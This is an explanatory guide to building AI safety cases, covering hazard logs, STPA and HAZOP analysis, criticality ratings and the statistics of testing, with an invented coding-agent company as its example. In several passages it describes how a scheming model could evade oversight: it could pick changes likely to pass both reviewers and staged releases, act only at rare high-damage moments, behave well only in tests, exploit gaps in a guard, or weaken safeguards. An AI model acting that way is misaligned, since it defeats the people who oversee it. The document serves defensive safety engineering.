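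The software around a model can measurably change its behaviour. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in different agent frameworks with the same prompts and tools. In Codex it behaved much like the bare model. In OpenClaw its score on harmless requests was 8.5 points higher, while its safety on harmful ones changed only a little. Results for the bare model therefore carry over to some frameworks better than to others, and a developer has to run the tests to find out which. The study doesn't show that a framework makes a model dangerous.

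### The environment

An author also has to describe the setting in which people will use the system. The reviewers ask which teams have access, for which tasks, how much autonomy the system has, and what tools and network connections it can use. They also ask who oversees it, how staff escalate problems, and what separates it from the rest of the company and the outside world. The description should also include the number of copies running at once.

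The term "internal deployment" leaves almost all of this unspecified, and even its meaning varies. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites one definition that covers systems available exclusively to the organisation that develops them, and another that allows for a few outside experts. At Google, the term could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across the whole company of about 185,000 people. Within Google DeepMind, the agent might work on AI research and safety tools, while across Google it might also change the code of Android or Chrome, each of which has 3.8 billion users by the reviewers' figures. The same test scores would then have to support a claim that covers far greater possible harm.

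Letting only Google DeepMind's staff use the agent wouldn't fully solve this. The reviewers point out that the barriers between Google DeepMind and the rest of Google may be weaker than those between Google and the internet. The author therefore has to describe both who may use the agent and which systems it can reach.

Evidence from a public release may not apply to internal use either. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Staff may be able to rewrite the system's instructions, and the system may be able to edit code or start training runs. It may also use other AI systems and change the software they depend on, which makes the boundary between systems hard to draw. The author can still describe the setup on a given date and list the connections at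 the boundary. The RobotCorp team also recommend recording how the system may change while the claim is in force.

Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for a public release should state whether the release is gradual or global, and whether users access the model through the developer's servers or can download it. The form of access also affects the system model, because a developer can't effectively take a downloadable model offline once people have copied it.

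### Two kinds of diagram

An architecture diagram shows the system's components, the connections between them and the system boundary. A reader can use it to check which components the developer tested and what the agent can reach. It doesn't show who is responsible for what, or whether those people know enough to do the job.

A control-loop diagram shows what controls each part of a system. It comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards that the *STPA Handbook* explains. Each controller, whether a person or software, appears above whatever it controls, with downward arrows for commands and upward arrows for feedback. A controller acts on its own model of what is happening below, and if that model is wrong, it can give a dangerous command even when every component works.

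The arrows stand for information, so the diagram links pilots and air traffic controllers even though they have no physical connection. An arrow shows that someone can send a command or a report, not that anyone will obey the command or that the report will be accurate. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few boxes, adding detail gradually and labelling each arrow precisely, so "revoke access to the code" is better than "command".

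Just drawing the control loops can expose flaws, such as someone having to give commands without the feedback needed to choose them, someone receiving feedback without being able to act on it, or two controllers being able to send conflicting commands. An architecture diagram can easily hide such problems, because a monitor looks the same on it whether or not anyone responds to its alerts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes a related case for analysing filters, monitors and incident response together, because they may interact in ways that studying each one separately would not reveal. The reviewers recommend using both control-loop and architecture diagrams, and treating the model as untrusted wherever it uses tools that could do serious damage.

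### The invented coding agent

The company with the three-line safety case is invented, and so are all its figures. Its 2,000 engineers use a coding agent that submits 10,000 changes a week, including 200 to settings that reach all customers at once. The head of engineering must decide whether the agent may keep submitting changes to the live service.

The original claim was that the agent posed "no unacceptable risk" of taking the service down. The tightened version reads:

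> The current version of the agent, used by the company's 2,000 engineers with the permissions and reviews described in the system model, has less than a 1 percent chance per year of causing an outage that cuts off more than half of all customers for over an hour.

The claim covers both mistakes and scheming. It excludes data theft and deliberate sabotage by an employee, which need separate cases. The company decided that it can tolerate such an outage about once in ten years from all causes, and that the agent may account for a tenth of that risk, which gives the 1 percent figure. The agent makes 200 changes a week to shared settings, or 10,400 a year. For the claim to hold, each change can have, on average, no more than about a one-in-a-million chance of causing the outage, even if nothing else the agent does could cause it.

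The company's argument depends on its engineers' approval, so the boundary has to include people. The system model follows the reviewers' eleven components:

| Component | In the invented company |
|---|---|
| Person setting the task | Any of the 2,000 engineers |
| Reviewer | A second engineer, who must approve each change before it goes live |
| Orchestrator | Splits the task into steps, runs tests and submits the change |
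| Prompt assembly | Combines the task, the coding rules and the relevant files |
| Memory | Keeps notes on each project between sessions |
| Language model | One fixed version |
| Access policy | The agent can read all code and submit changes, but can't approve them or open live databases |
| Tool gateway | Code editor and test servers, with no internet access |
| Monitors | Automatic checks that flag risky changes |
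| Logs | Every prompt, action and approval |
| Incident response | An operations team on call, which can undo any change |

The environment is ordinary product work. The agent works unattended until it submits a change, and each engineer has an average of five changes a week to review. The customers and the company that rents out the servers are outside the system boundary.

The system model already helps with the doubts about the original argument. The agent can't delete a live database, because it has no access to one. But its test servers share computing power with the live service, so it could slow the service down without anyone approving a change. The company has to record this in its hazard log.

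When the company draws the control loops, it also finds that the operations team can't suspend the agent. The team sees the live service's error rate and can undo a change, but if the agent kept submitting bad changes and reviewers kept approving them, the team could only undo them one at a time. The company therefore gives the team the power to suspend the agent and adds this to the system model before continuing the argument.

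## Keeping a hazard log

After modelling its system, a developer can look for hazards and record each one in a hazard log, which it keeps up to date for as long as the system is in use.

English health care offers a good model for hazard logs. It has two standards for managing the risks of health software, DCB0129 for the companies that make it and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. A company that wants the NHS to list its product for purchase has to submit a hazard log under DCB0129. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety* (2026), the log must record each hazard from detection to monitoring, with timestamps or version control. The standards date from 2009, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* names AI among the technologies they don't adequately address. A frontier developer can therefore borrow the form of the log but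 has to find its own hazards and set its own limits.

### What goes in an entry

The hazard log for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which sets out what a shared care record should contain, has twelve columns. The first five give each hazard's number, name, description, potential effect on patients and possible causes. The next four cover the existing controls, a risk rating based on likelihood and consequence, the proposed controls and a second rating that takes them into account. The remaining three are for notes on actions, the owner of the residual risk and the hazard's status.

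A log for a frontier safety case also needs a column for targets, each stating the highest risk the developer will accept from that hazard. Health organisations may apply a general rule instead. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) allows low or moderate residual risks. It allows significant risks if the trust can show that it has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable, and high risks only in exceptional cases where the clinical benefits justify them. The trust applies this rule to one hazard at a time, so a project with fifty moderate hazards could pass. If the targets are numerical, a developer can add them up and compare the total with the limit in its top-level claim. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for military projects, includes probability targets of this kind.

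The other extra column links each hazard to the claim it affects. If a control turns out not to work, reviewers can see which part of the argument fails.

People fill in the columns differently, starting with the hazard itself. White (2019), in *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards*, argues that hazard entries in the NHS rarely describe the harm patients could suffer, and proposes describing a scenario that ends in a credible injury. "The agent writes bad code" would be a poor entry for the same reason. It is only a cause, so a reader can't tell whether the result would be a misspelt button or a day without service.

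Severity scales from other industries may be too short for frontier AI. In the Civil Aviation Authority's *Hazard Log Template*, the top level of five covers any accident, death or destroyed equipment, so one death and ten thousand deaths would get the same score. The scoring rule can also hide the worst outcomes. The team behind the NHS log rated each hazard by its highest combination of likelihood and severity, and when two combinations tied, it generally recorded the less severe one, even though it knew that missing information might very occasionally lead to a patient's death. A frontier developer should give a rare catastrophe its own entry, because otherwise a milder and likelier outcome of the same hazard may determine the rating.

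The columns for controls cause the most confusion. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by a consultancy that runs courses on the standards, reports that organisations interpret "existing controls" and "initial clinical risk" very differently. Safehand counts a control as existing only if it is already part of the clinical setting, such as professional training, and treats everything else as an addition that lowers the residual risk. Similarly, an AI developer's log should state whether "initial risk" refers to the model before or after training to refuse harmful requests. The Ministry of Defence also wants reports from the log to separate controls already in place from those still planned. A developer that counts a planned monitor as already in place reports a lower residual risk than it has achieved.

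The NHS log lists an owner for the residual risk, whereas the Ministry of Defence assigns an owner to each control. One hazard may need a design change from one team and training from another. A frontier developer needs both kinds of owner, since someone has to accept the risk and other people have to keep the controls working. At the Ministry of Defence, only an administrator can edit the log, and nobody should delete a hazard. If a hazard no longer seems relevant, the administrator closes the entry and records the reason, such as "not considered credible". Reviewers can then check the hazards that the developer dismissed, perhaps with too much confidence.

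Google DeepMind instead described its three sabotage routes in prose, where a missing detail, such as who is responsible for a control or how much risk remains, is easier to overlook than an empty cell in a table. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues also found no sign that the company had used a recognised method to identify the three routes.

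### Finding the hazards

AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards. These methods are useful, but their results depend heavily on who takes part. A systematic method gives the team a fixed set of questions to ask about every part of the system.

STPA, the method behind the control-loop diagrams, is one of these. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius applied it to a hypothetical AI company whose researchers use an agent that can change code and browse the web. The threat was that the agent would send sensitive code outside the company. The analysis had four stages:

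1. Mylius listed the losses the company wants to avoid, such as the loss of intellectual property, and used 18 hazards that could lead to them. Each hazard can be turned into a constraint, so "the agent transmits sensitive data to external entities" becomes a rule that it must not.
2. The next step was to draw the control loops. For example, the team that runs the safeguards can shut the agent down, and the software around the agent can reset its memory.
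3. For each command, Mylius asked whether it could lead to a hazard if nobody gave it, if someone gave it wrongly, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or not long enough. One result was a shutdown that comes too late.
4. Finally, Mylius worked out why each of a selection of these failures might happen.

The last stage produced the most interesting results, because it found problems that testing the model wouldn't reveal. The team might delay a shutdown because of commercial pressure to finish urgent research, and security staff might not have the authority to insist on shutting down. A memory reset might fail unnoticed because nobody had set up a check that it worked.

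Mylius took the scenario from a 2025 sketch of a safety case by Korbak and colleagues, and argues that addressing these factors would have strengthened the sketch, though it was never meant to be exhaustive. The study is good evidence that STPA finds organisational problems that are easy to overlook, but weaker evidence that it does better than a well-run workshop, because no second team analysed the same scenario with an unstructured method. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same problems.

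The usual objection to STPA is that it takes a lot of work. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is little effort for Google, but covering every internal use of a frontier model would take much more. A team can reduce the work by pursuing only the failures that could lead to the losses it cares about most. The team also records which hazards each unsafe command could cause. If the company later changes who can order a shutdown, it can use these records to find the entries and claims that need revising.

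HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is an older method from the chemical industry. A team goes through a design one part at a time, states what is supposed to happen there, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "part of", "other than" and "late". For example, the invented company requires a second engineer to approve each of the agent's changes. With "no", the team might identify a change that goes live without approval. With "part of", they might identify a reviewer who reads only the first few files, and with "other than", a change that goes live in a different version from the one approved.

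HAZOP is easy to learn and good at finding departures from the intended design. It is less suited to finding hazards where every part works as its designer intended but the combination is unsafe. For example, a reviewer might skim a change because the automatic checks passed, while the people who wrote the checks assumed a reviewer would read everything. STPA is meant partly to find hazards of this kind.

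### What a completeness argument can show

A developer that has used one of these methods can argue that its search was thorough. It can publish or share the system model, the list of commands and the answers to each question about each command. A reviewer can then pick a few commands and check whether the resulting hazards are in the log.

But no such argument can prove that the log contains every hazard. The team asks questions only about what is in the system model, so it won't ask how a connection could fail if that connection was never drawn. The answers also depend on the team's knowledge. People are unlikely to list a failure that requires an ability they don't know the model has, and a new version of a frontier model may well have such abilities.

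A second, independent search helps estimate how many hazards the log is missing. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to do their own analysis and compare it with the developer's. Suppose the developer's team finds 20 hazards and the reviewers find 15, of which 12 are the same. A formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The two teams have found 23 between them, which leaves two that neither found. The real total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, and both teams will have found the obvious ones. If the two lists hardly overlap, the log is clearly far from complete.

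### Risk pathways

A risk pathway is a sequence of events by which the deployed system could cause harm. Barrett and colleagues brainstormed pathways for a frontier model that a company's staff use internally, and sorted them into two classes. In "harm-materialisation" pathways, the system directly causes severe harm, either by pursuing its own aims or through human or machine error. In "precursor" pathways, something weakens the safeguards, and a later model causes harm that those safeguards would have prevented.

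A misaligned model could weaken safeguards deliberately. Safeguards may also weaken gradually as staff hand over more work to a reliable AI, until they no longer understand that work well enough to check it. The reviewers consider this drift highly plausible wherever oversight is weak, and deliberate undermining less plausible but becoming more so.

A hazard log needs separate entries for mistakes. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures resulted from mistakes and did not depend on anyone concealing anything. A developer that looks only for scheming would leave such hazards out of its log, even though an agent that submits thousands of changes a week seems more likely to cause an outage by mistake than on purpose.

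Precursor pathways are hard to log because they do no damage at first. The best solution is to link each one to the controls it would weaken. In the invented company, for example, engineers who have approved hundreds of good changes may start to skim new ones. The company should record this as a hazard and link it to every entry that relies on their review.

### A worked entry

One of those entries, again with invented figures, concerns the agent's changes to settings that reach all customers at once. The agent makes 10,400 of these a year. The company estimates that 1 in 10,000 is harmful, meaning that it would cause the outage described in the top-level claim if it went live everywhere. Reviewers miss 1 harmful change in 100. The expected number of harmful releases per year is therefore

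10,400 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 ≈ 0.01

or about one a century. That sounds rare, but the top-level claim allows less than a 1 percent chance per year from everything the agent does, and this hazard alone would use up the whole allowance. The company has given it a tenth of the allowance, a target of 0.001 per year. The rest is for other hazards, such as the agent's test servers taking computing power from the live service.

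To meet the target, the company adds a staged release. New settings go to a small group of customers first, and the operations team stops the release if errors rise. In trials, this stopped 95 percent of harmful changes, which leaves 5 percent:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

This result is half the target, but it depends on every figure in the calculation. If reviewers miss 1 harmful change in 10, the result rises to about 0.005, five times the target, even if the staged release works as well as before. Such a decline in review is plausible. Barrett and colleagues point out that human reviewers tend to trust automated work too readily, tire of alerts and run short of time, and that the model's own output may mislead them.

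The rate of harmful changes is also hard to establish. If the company watched the agent for a year and saw no harmful changes, the true rate could still be nearly three a year, at the 95 percent confidence level. The residual risk would then be about 0.0015, which is above the target.

Multiplying the figures also assumes that the two controls fail independently. The trials measured the share of all harmful changes that the staged release stops, but the residual risk depends on the share it stops of the changes reviewers miss, which may be harder to catch. For instance, a setting that fails only when all customers use it at once may look fine to a reviewer and also work for a small group. If the staged release stops only half of the changes that reviewers miss, the residual risk is again about 0.005. It has to stop at least 90 percent of them to meet the target.

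Both controls may also fail for a reason unrelated to the change. Before a deadline, reviewers may hurry while the operations team cuts the trial period short. A scheming model could choose changes that are likely to get past both controls. The company should therefore plant harmful changes in an exercise, collect the ones that reviewers miss, and test the staged release on those. Until it has done so, the honest entry looks like this:

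| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | H-03 |
| Hazard | A setting that would take the service down is about to reach all customers |
| Causes | A mistake by the agent, an unclear task, or scheming |
| Consequences | More than half of customers lose service for over an hour |
| Severity | Major, on the company's own scale |
| Controls in place | Review by a second engineer (owner: head of product development); staged release (owner: head of operations) |
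| Risk before the staged release | About 0.01 a year |
| Target | Below 0.001 a year |
| Residual risk | About 0.0005 a year if the controls fail independently; possibly 0.005 if they don't |
| Owner of the residual risk | Head of engineering |
| Status | Open until the company has tested the two controls together |
| Claim supported | The agent has less than a 1 percent chance per year of causing such an outage |

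### Publishing the log and adding near-misses

At least one health body, the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH), already publishes the hazard log for software it makes to plot children's growth. The *Digital Growth Charts Hazard Log* is on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each hazard has its own page, with labels for severity and likelihood, where anyone can comment. RCPCH's *Post-Market Surveillance (PMS)* explains that far more people can spot and report a problem when the code and discussion are public.

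Growth charts involve few dangerous secrets, so a frontier developer can't simply copy this example. But it can usually publish each hazard's identifier, consequences, severity, target, residual risk, status and linked claim, and its owners' job titles. It can also describe most hazards in general terms. Causes and controls need more care, because the details could help someone defeat the safeguards. The invented company could safely reveal that a second engineer reviews each change, but not exactly which patterns its automatic checks look for.

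Since the log keeps changing, the public version has to be a snapshot. The Ministry of Defence calls this a hazard log report and ties it to a given date. A frontier developer could add a list of the entries it has opened, closed or rated differently since the previous report.

Some of those changes should come from near-misses, events that did no harm but could have. The Ministry of Defence updates its logs after any relevant incident, including one during testing, and Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same with near-misses and unusual model behaviour. Staff need a simple way to report these, and the log's administrator should link each report to an existing entry or open a new one. A near-miss that fits no existing entry means the original search overlooked something.

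Near-misses also test the risk estimates. The invented company estimates that reviewers will catch about one harmful change a year. If they catch five, the agent is probably making such changes more often than the company assumed. To notice this, the company has to record why reviewers reject each change, not just that they did. The company also estimates that the staged release will have to stop a harmful change only about once a century. If it stops one in its first year, the company should recalculate the risk even though the safeguard worked, because under its estimates there was only a 1 percent chance of that happening.

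## Rating criticality and matching the evidence to it

Readers of a safety case can't judge its evidence until they know how critical the system is, meaning how much depends on its not failing. Passing the same test 300 times in a row is plenty of evidence for a tool that suggests file names, but far too little for one that flies an aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the confidence people need in a system varies by orders of magnitude between everyday and dangerous uses, and that a developer can't make up the difference by trying harder with everyday methods.

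A safety case must state how often the system fails and how sure the author is of that figure. A company might claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 uses with 95 percent confidence, which means it expects one in twenty such claims to be wrong. Higher criticality calls for a lower failure rate and more confidence in it.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to rate the decision itself by asking how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether they could reverse it. The same model may therefore need stronger evidence for release as a download than for use by the company's own staff, because the company can withdraw it from staff within minutes.

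### The automotive scheme

The car industry has a well-known way of rating criticality. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard on three scales. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, set them out in a 2018 study of automated lane centring:

- Severity is how badly the hazard could hurt people, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (death, or injuries that the victim may not survive).
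- Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It is not the probability of the failure itself.
- Controllability is how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm by reacting in time, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The three ratings together give the hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (the least demanding) to D (the most). QM, for "quality management", means that ordinary good practice is enough.

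| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A steering failure that could kill (S3), in a situation the car is often in (E4), with nobody able to take over (C3), is rated D. If the failure were dangerous only in a situation the car seldom meets (E2), the crash would be just as deadly but the rating would drop to B.

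NHTSA rated each hazard across 48 driving situations and kept the worst result, so a good rating on an empty road couldn't offset a bad one near pedestrians.

### Why the scheme doesn't transfer directly

Even for cars, guidance on assigning the classes can be narrow. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) covers only collisions linked to the systems that control a vehicle's motion. All three scales are hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model.

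The severity scale stops at death, as the Civil Aviation Authority's does. An outage that injures nobody is S0, and the invented company's loss of service to half its customers wouldn't appear in the table. An AI developer needs a scale that goes higher and also covers financial loss.

NHTSA could build its driving situations from four variables: speed, type of road, the driver's manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians. Nobody has a comparable list for a model that people use for almost anything, and as Bloomfield and Rushby note, the developer of such a model may not know where others will deploy it. The exposure scale also assumes that dangerous situations arise independently of the failure. A car's steering is no more likely to fail on a cliff road than on any other. But a scheming model, or a person misusing a model, could wait for the rare moment when acting would do the most damage,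 and then a low exposure rating would be very weak evidence that the risk is low.

Controllability assumes a driver. NHTSA found no clear guidance in the standard for highly automated vehicles, some of which have no steering wheel, so it gave them the worst rating, C3. For cars that steer themselves while the driver watches the road, it made two assessments, one with an attentive driver and one with a distracted driver, because some drivers will foreseeably stop watching. AI developers could use the same method, rating each hazard once for a reviewer who reads every change and once for a reviewer who skims, and keeping the worse rating.

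Adding the ratings together is also a problem. A potentially fatal hazard with low exposure (E2) that people can easily control (C1) is rated QM, which requires no special precautions, so a developer can justify skipping them by making optimistic assumptions about exposure and control. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, avoids this by using severity alone. That seems better for catastrophic harms, at least until developers have real data on exposure and control.

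Feakins and colleagues compare integrity levels with the levels that AI companies set for themselves, such as Google DeepMind's critical capability levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. The two are only partly alike, because a capability level describes what a model can do, while criticality also depends on where people use the model and whether they could stop it. Integrity levels usually rest on industry standards, which frontier AI doesn't have yet. Feakins and colleagues think equivalent standards would help, despite safety engineers' long-standing reservations about integrity levels in their own field.

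### How reviewers rated an internal model

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues themselves rated the criticality of Google DeepMind's case using the same three factors.

They put severity at the highest level on any recognised scale, because the possible outcomes included worldwide disruption of Google's services, attacks on critical infrastructure and help with biological weapons. They judged that exposure would be high if staff across Google used the model, and substantial even if only Google DeepMind did, because that company builds frontier AI. On controllability, they reasoned that scheming is covert by definition and that the paper includes too little detail about oversight for anyone to rely on that oversight. They concluded that the case's criticality was high.

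A criticality rating has to assume that the safety case's claim is false, because its purpose is to find out what would happen then. If the case argues that a model can't scheme well, the rating has to assume that it can. But a single overall rating conceals a lot of variation. For the pathway in which a misaligned model directly causes harm, the reviewers rated criticality as medium to high. They thought the chances of recovery were moderate if someone noticed early that the model had disabled a safeguard, and very low after an attack on infrastructure. A developer should publish the rating for each hazard as well as the overall one.

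The reviewers say that a system with this profile in cars or aviation would need formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets, diverse and independent evidence, rigorous verification and independent assessment. Google DeepMind's case fell short of this, which the reviewers attribute to the state of the field rather than to one company.

The invented company's outage is less critical. It would be expensive, but nobody would die. Exposure is high, because the agent changes shared settings about 200 times a week. Controllability is fairly good, since the operations team can halt a staged release, undo a change or suspend the agent. The company settles on a medium rating, for which its rules require measured failure rates at 95 percent confidence and a check by someone outside the product team.

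### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 99 percent confidence it would be about 4.6, so a more critical system held to that level needs about 50 percent more trials to support the same failure rate.

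The invented company's hazard log relies on two estimates that the company can test in this way. One is that 1 in 10,000 of the agent's changes to shared settings is harmful. To support that, the company needs about 30,000 such changes in a row with none harmful, which would take nearly three years at 200 a week. The agent's other 9,800 changes a week don't count, because they don't reach all customers at once. The other estimate is that reviewers miss 1 harmful change in 100. To support that, the company has to plant about 300 faults and see reviewers catch every one. If they miss one, it needs about 475 faults in total, with no further misses.

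An agent that only just meets the company's claim will probably fail these tests. If exactly 1 in 10,000 of its changes is harmful, the chance that 30,000 changes include no harmful ones is only 5 percent. To have an even chance of passing, the agent would have to make harmful changes at less than a quarter of the rate the company claims.

The log also depends on the staged release stopping at least 90 percent of the harmful changes that reviewers miss. To show this, the company needs 29 harmful changes that reviewers missed, and the staged release must have stopped all of them. If reviewers miss only 1 in 100, the company has to plant about 2,900 faults to get 29 past them.

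The arithmetic also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Faults that an engineer invents quickly may be easier to spot than the agent's own, and reviewers who know about the exercise will look harder. The people checking the agent's work must also recognise harmful changes. If they recognise only half of them, the company needs twice as many clean changes. A scheming model that can tell a trial from real work can behave well in every trial, so running more trials won't help.

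### Why testing alone can't support one in a billion

In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure should be so rare that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of a given type, which engineers express as a rate of about one per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the testing needed at about 115,000 years, or roughly a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this rate with 95 percent confidence takes three billion hours without a failure.

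The number of trials is less of an obstacle for AI than for aircraft, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. If each trial took seconds and cost one cent, three billion would cost $30 million, which a frontier developer could afford. The main difficulty is making the trials representative. Suppose they leave out a situation that arises once in a million uses, and the system always fails in it. All three billion trials could then succeed even though the true failure rate was a thousand times higher than the developer claimed.

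Barrett and colleagues use this argument against Google DeepMind's case. They write that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this by black-box testing (looking only at what a system does) alone. They don't say whether the figure is per hour, per task or per year, so it shouldn't be applied to AI without a unit. A developer can derive its own target from the harm it will tolerate and the number of uses. The invented company did this and got a target of about one outage per million changes to shared settings. Demonstrating even that rate would take three million changes without an outage, or almost 290 years.

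A defender of capability tests could reply that inability is different from a low failure rate. Someone who knows no Chinese won't translate a Chinese poem even on the billionth attempt. The reply is good when the task is far beyond the model. It is weaker when the model sometimes succeeds, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on three of its awareness tests, or when better prompts and tools would make success possible. An inability argument therefore needs a wide margin between what the model can do and what the harm would require.

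#### Starting with more than test results

Bloomfield and Rushby get round the problem mainly by combining testing with confidence gained beforehand, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. If the invented company starts out treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, then after 30,000 clean changes the chance of at least one harmful change among the next 30,000 is still about 50 percent. If it instead had good reason, before any testing, to be 90 percent sure that the agent could never make such a change, the same test results would put that chance below 3 percent, even on the worst assumption about the other 10 percent.

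Engineers can get that early confidence in conventional software from its design, from reading the code and sometimes from mathematical proof. Nobody understands the inner workings of a large neural network well enough to do the same, so the 90 percent is the hard part for a frontier model.

It is easier to be confident about a simple component. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, a separate and thoroughly checked program that blocks the AI's unsafe actions as they happen. Suppose the guard lets through 1 unsafe action in 10,000. If it fails independently of the AI, the AI needs an unsafe-action rate of only 1 in 100,000 for the combined rate to be one in a billion. About 300,000 trials without an unsafe action would support the AI's rate. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming such independence, and a model that knows how the guard works may look for its gaps.

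The best option is a design that makes the failure impossible. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material, which is a much stronger argument than any estimate of how unlikely an explosion is. Likewise, the invented company doesn't need to measure how often its agent deletes live databases, because the agent has no access to them.

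Another approach is to start with a small deployment and use its clean record to justify a slightly larger one. This "bootstrapping" suits AI companies, which often release products in stages. But early users bear the risk when there is the least evidence of safety, and a new version of the model may make the old record irrelevant. Bootstrapping also doesn't work for irreversible catastrophes, because the first failure would be the one the safety case was supposed to rule out.

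#### Other kinds of evidence and smaller claims

Barrett and colleagues want developers to combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience, reasons for design choices, independent assessment and evidence about the development process. Combining kinds of evidence helps most when they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. For example, five tests and a record of how a model behaved in real work are much more valuable than eleven tests that the model could deliberately fail.

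Unlike test scores, process evidence can show that the company deployed the version it tested, that the model couldn't tamper with the software that scored it, and that someone had the authority to stop the release. Feakins and colleagues think arguments about the organisation matter for highly capable systems too, because a powerful system that nobody fully understands has more need of a safe organisation around it. That seems right, but process evidence has a shorter track record in AI than in aviation, where decades of accident data show what careful development achieves. Nobody can yet say how much safer a given training practice makes a frontier model.

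The most practical reply is to claim less. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between weak, modest and strong assurance, and not every use of AI needs the strongest. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue for aiming at "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". A developer that can't show that a model is safe everywhere may still be able to show that it is safe for a limited task, with a guard and people who can undo its mistakes. This only works if the developer keeps to that task.

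### What to disclose about each test

Readers can compare the evidence with the criticality only if they know how the developer ran its tests. Barrett and colleagues list what it should disclose, and most of the list matters for any public case:

- The design of the test, including the tasks, what counted as success and which version of the model took it. The number of attempts belongs here too, because without it nobody can work out an upper bound.
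- The prompts, tools, monitors and scaffolding.
- The thresholds and how the developer chose them. Ideally, each one comes from a target in the hazard log. If the developer set a pass mark after seeing the results, it should admit this.
- Any human baselines, with the number of people, their skills and how much time they had. Beating three tired volunteers is different from beating three experts.
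- What the developer did to check for deliberate underperformance and to draw out the model's full ability, and which checks it left out.
- The reasons for thinking that the test stands for the real risk.

The last item is the hardest to write. Most tests use a proxy task, a safe stand-in for the harmful act, because it would be dangerous to let a model sabotage real research to find out whether it can. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a developer measured from the more useful claim it draws from the measurement. For example, a developer might measure that "Reviewers caught all 300 planted faults" and conclude that "Reviewers catch at least 99 percent of the agent's harmful changes." The conclusion follows only if the planted faults are as hard to spot as the agent's.

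A good explanation of a proxy task lists the steps a real attempt would involve and identifies which ones the test includes. It also covers other possible causes of the result. For example, a model may fail a test of situational awareness because it handles files badly, in which case it would pass with better tools.

### A plan from requirement to test

The reviewers also ask for a verification and validation plan, which matches each safety requirement with the test that supports it and the confidence the developer needs. The invented company's plan might begin like this:

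| Requirement | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 10,000 of the agent's changes to shared settings is harmful | Engineers outside the product team examine every such change | 30,000 changes, none harmful |
| Reviewers miss at most 1 harmful change in 100 | Staff plant faults in ordinary work without warning the reviewers | 300 faults, all caught |
| The staged release stops at least 90 percent of the harmful changes that reviewers miss | Staff put the missed faults through a staged release on a copy of the service | 29 faults, all stopped |
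| No change goes live without approval | Security staff inspect the permission settings and try to get round them | No way round found |
| The agent's test servers can't slow the live service | Engineers cap the servers' computing power, then run them at the cap | No slowdown |

Each of the first three results is at 95 percent confidence, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15 percent. The last two requirements depend mainly on design, so they don't need thousands of trials.

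Writing the plan exposes two problems before anyone has run a test. If reviewers catch all 300 planted faults, the company will have no missed faults to test the staged release with, so it will have to plant thousands more or make some much harder to spot. The company also can't finish the first test before the head of engineering has to decide. It could collect changes faster by rerunning the agent on old tasks, if those tasks resemble current ones. Otherwise it could make a smaller claim and let the agent only suggest changes to shared settings, which engineers would write and submit.

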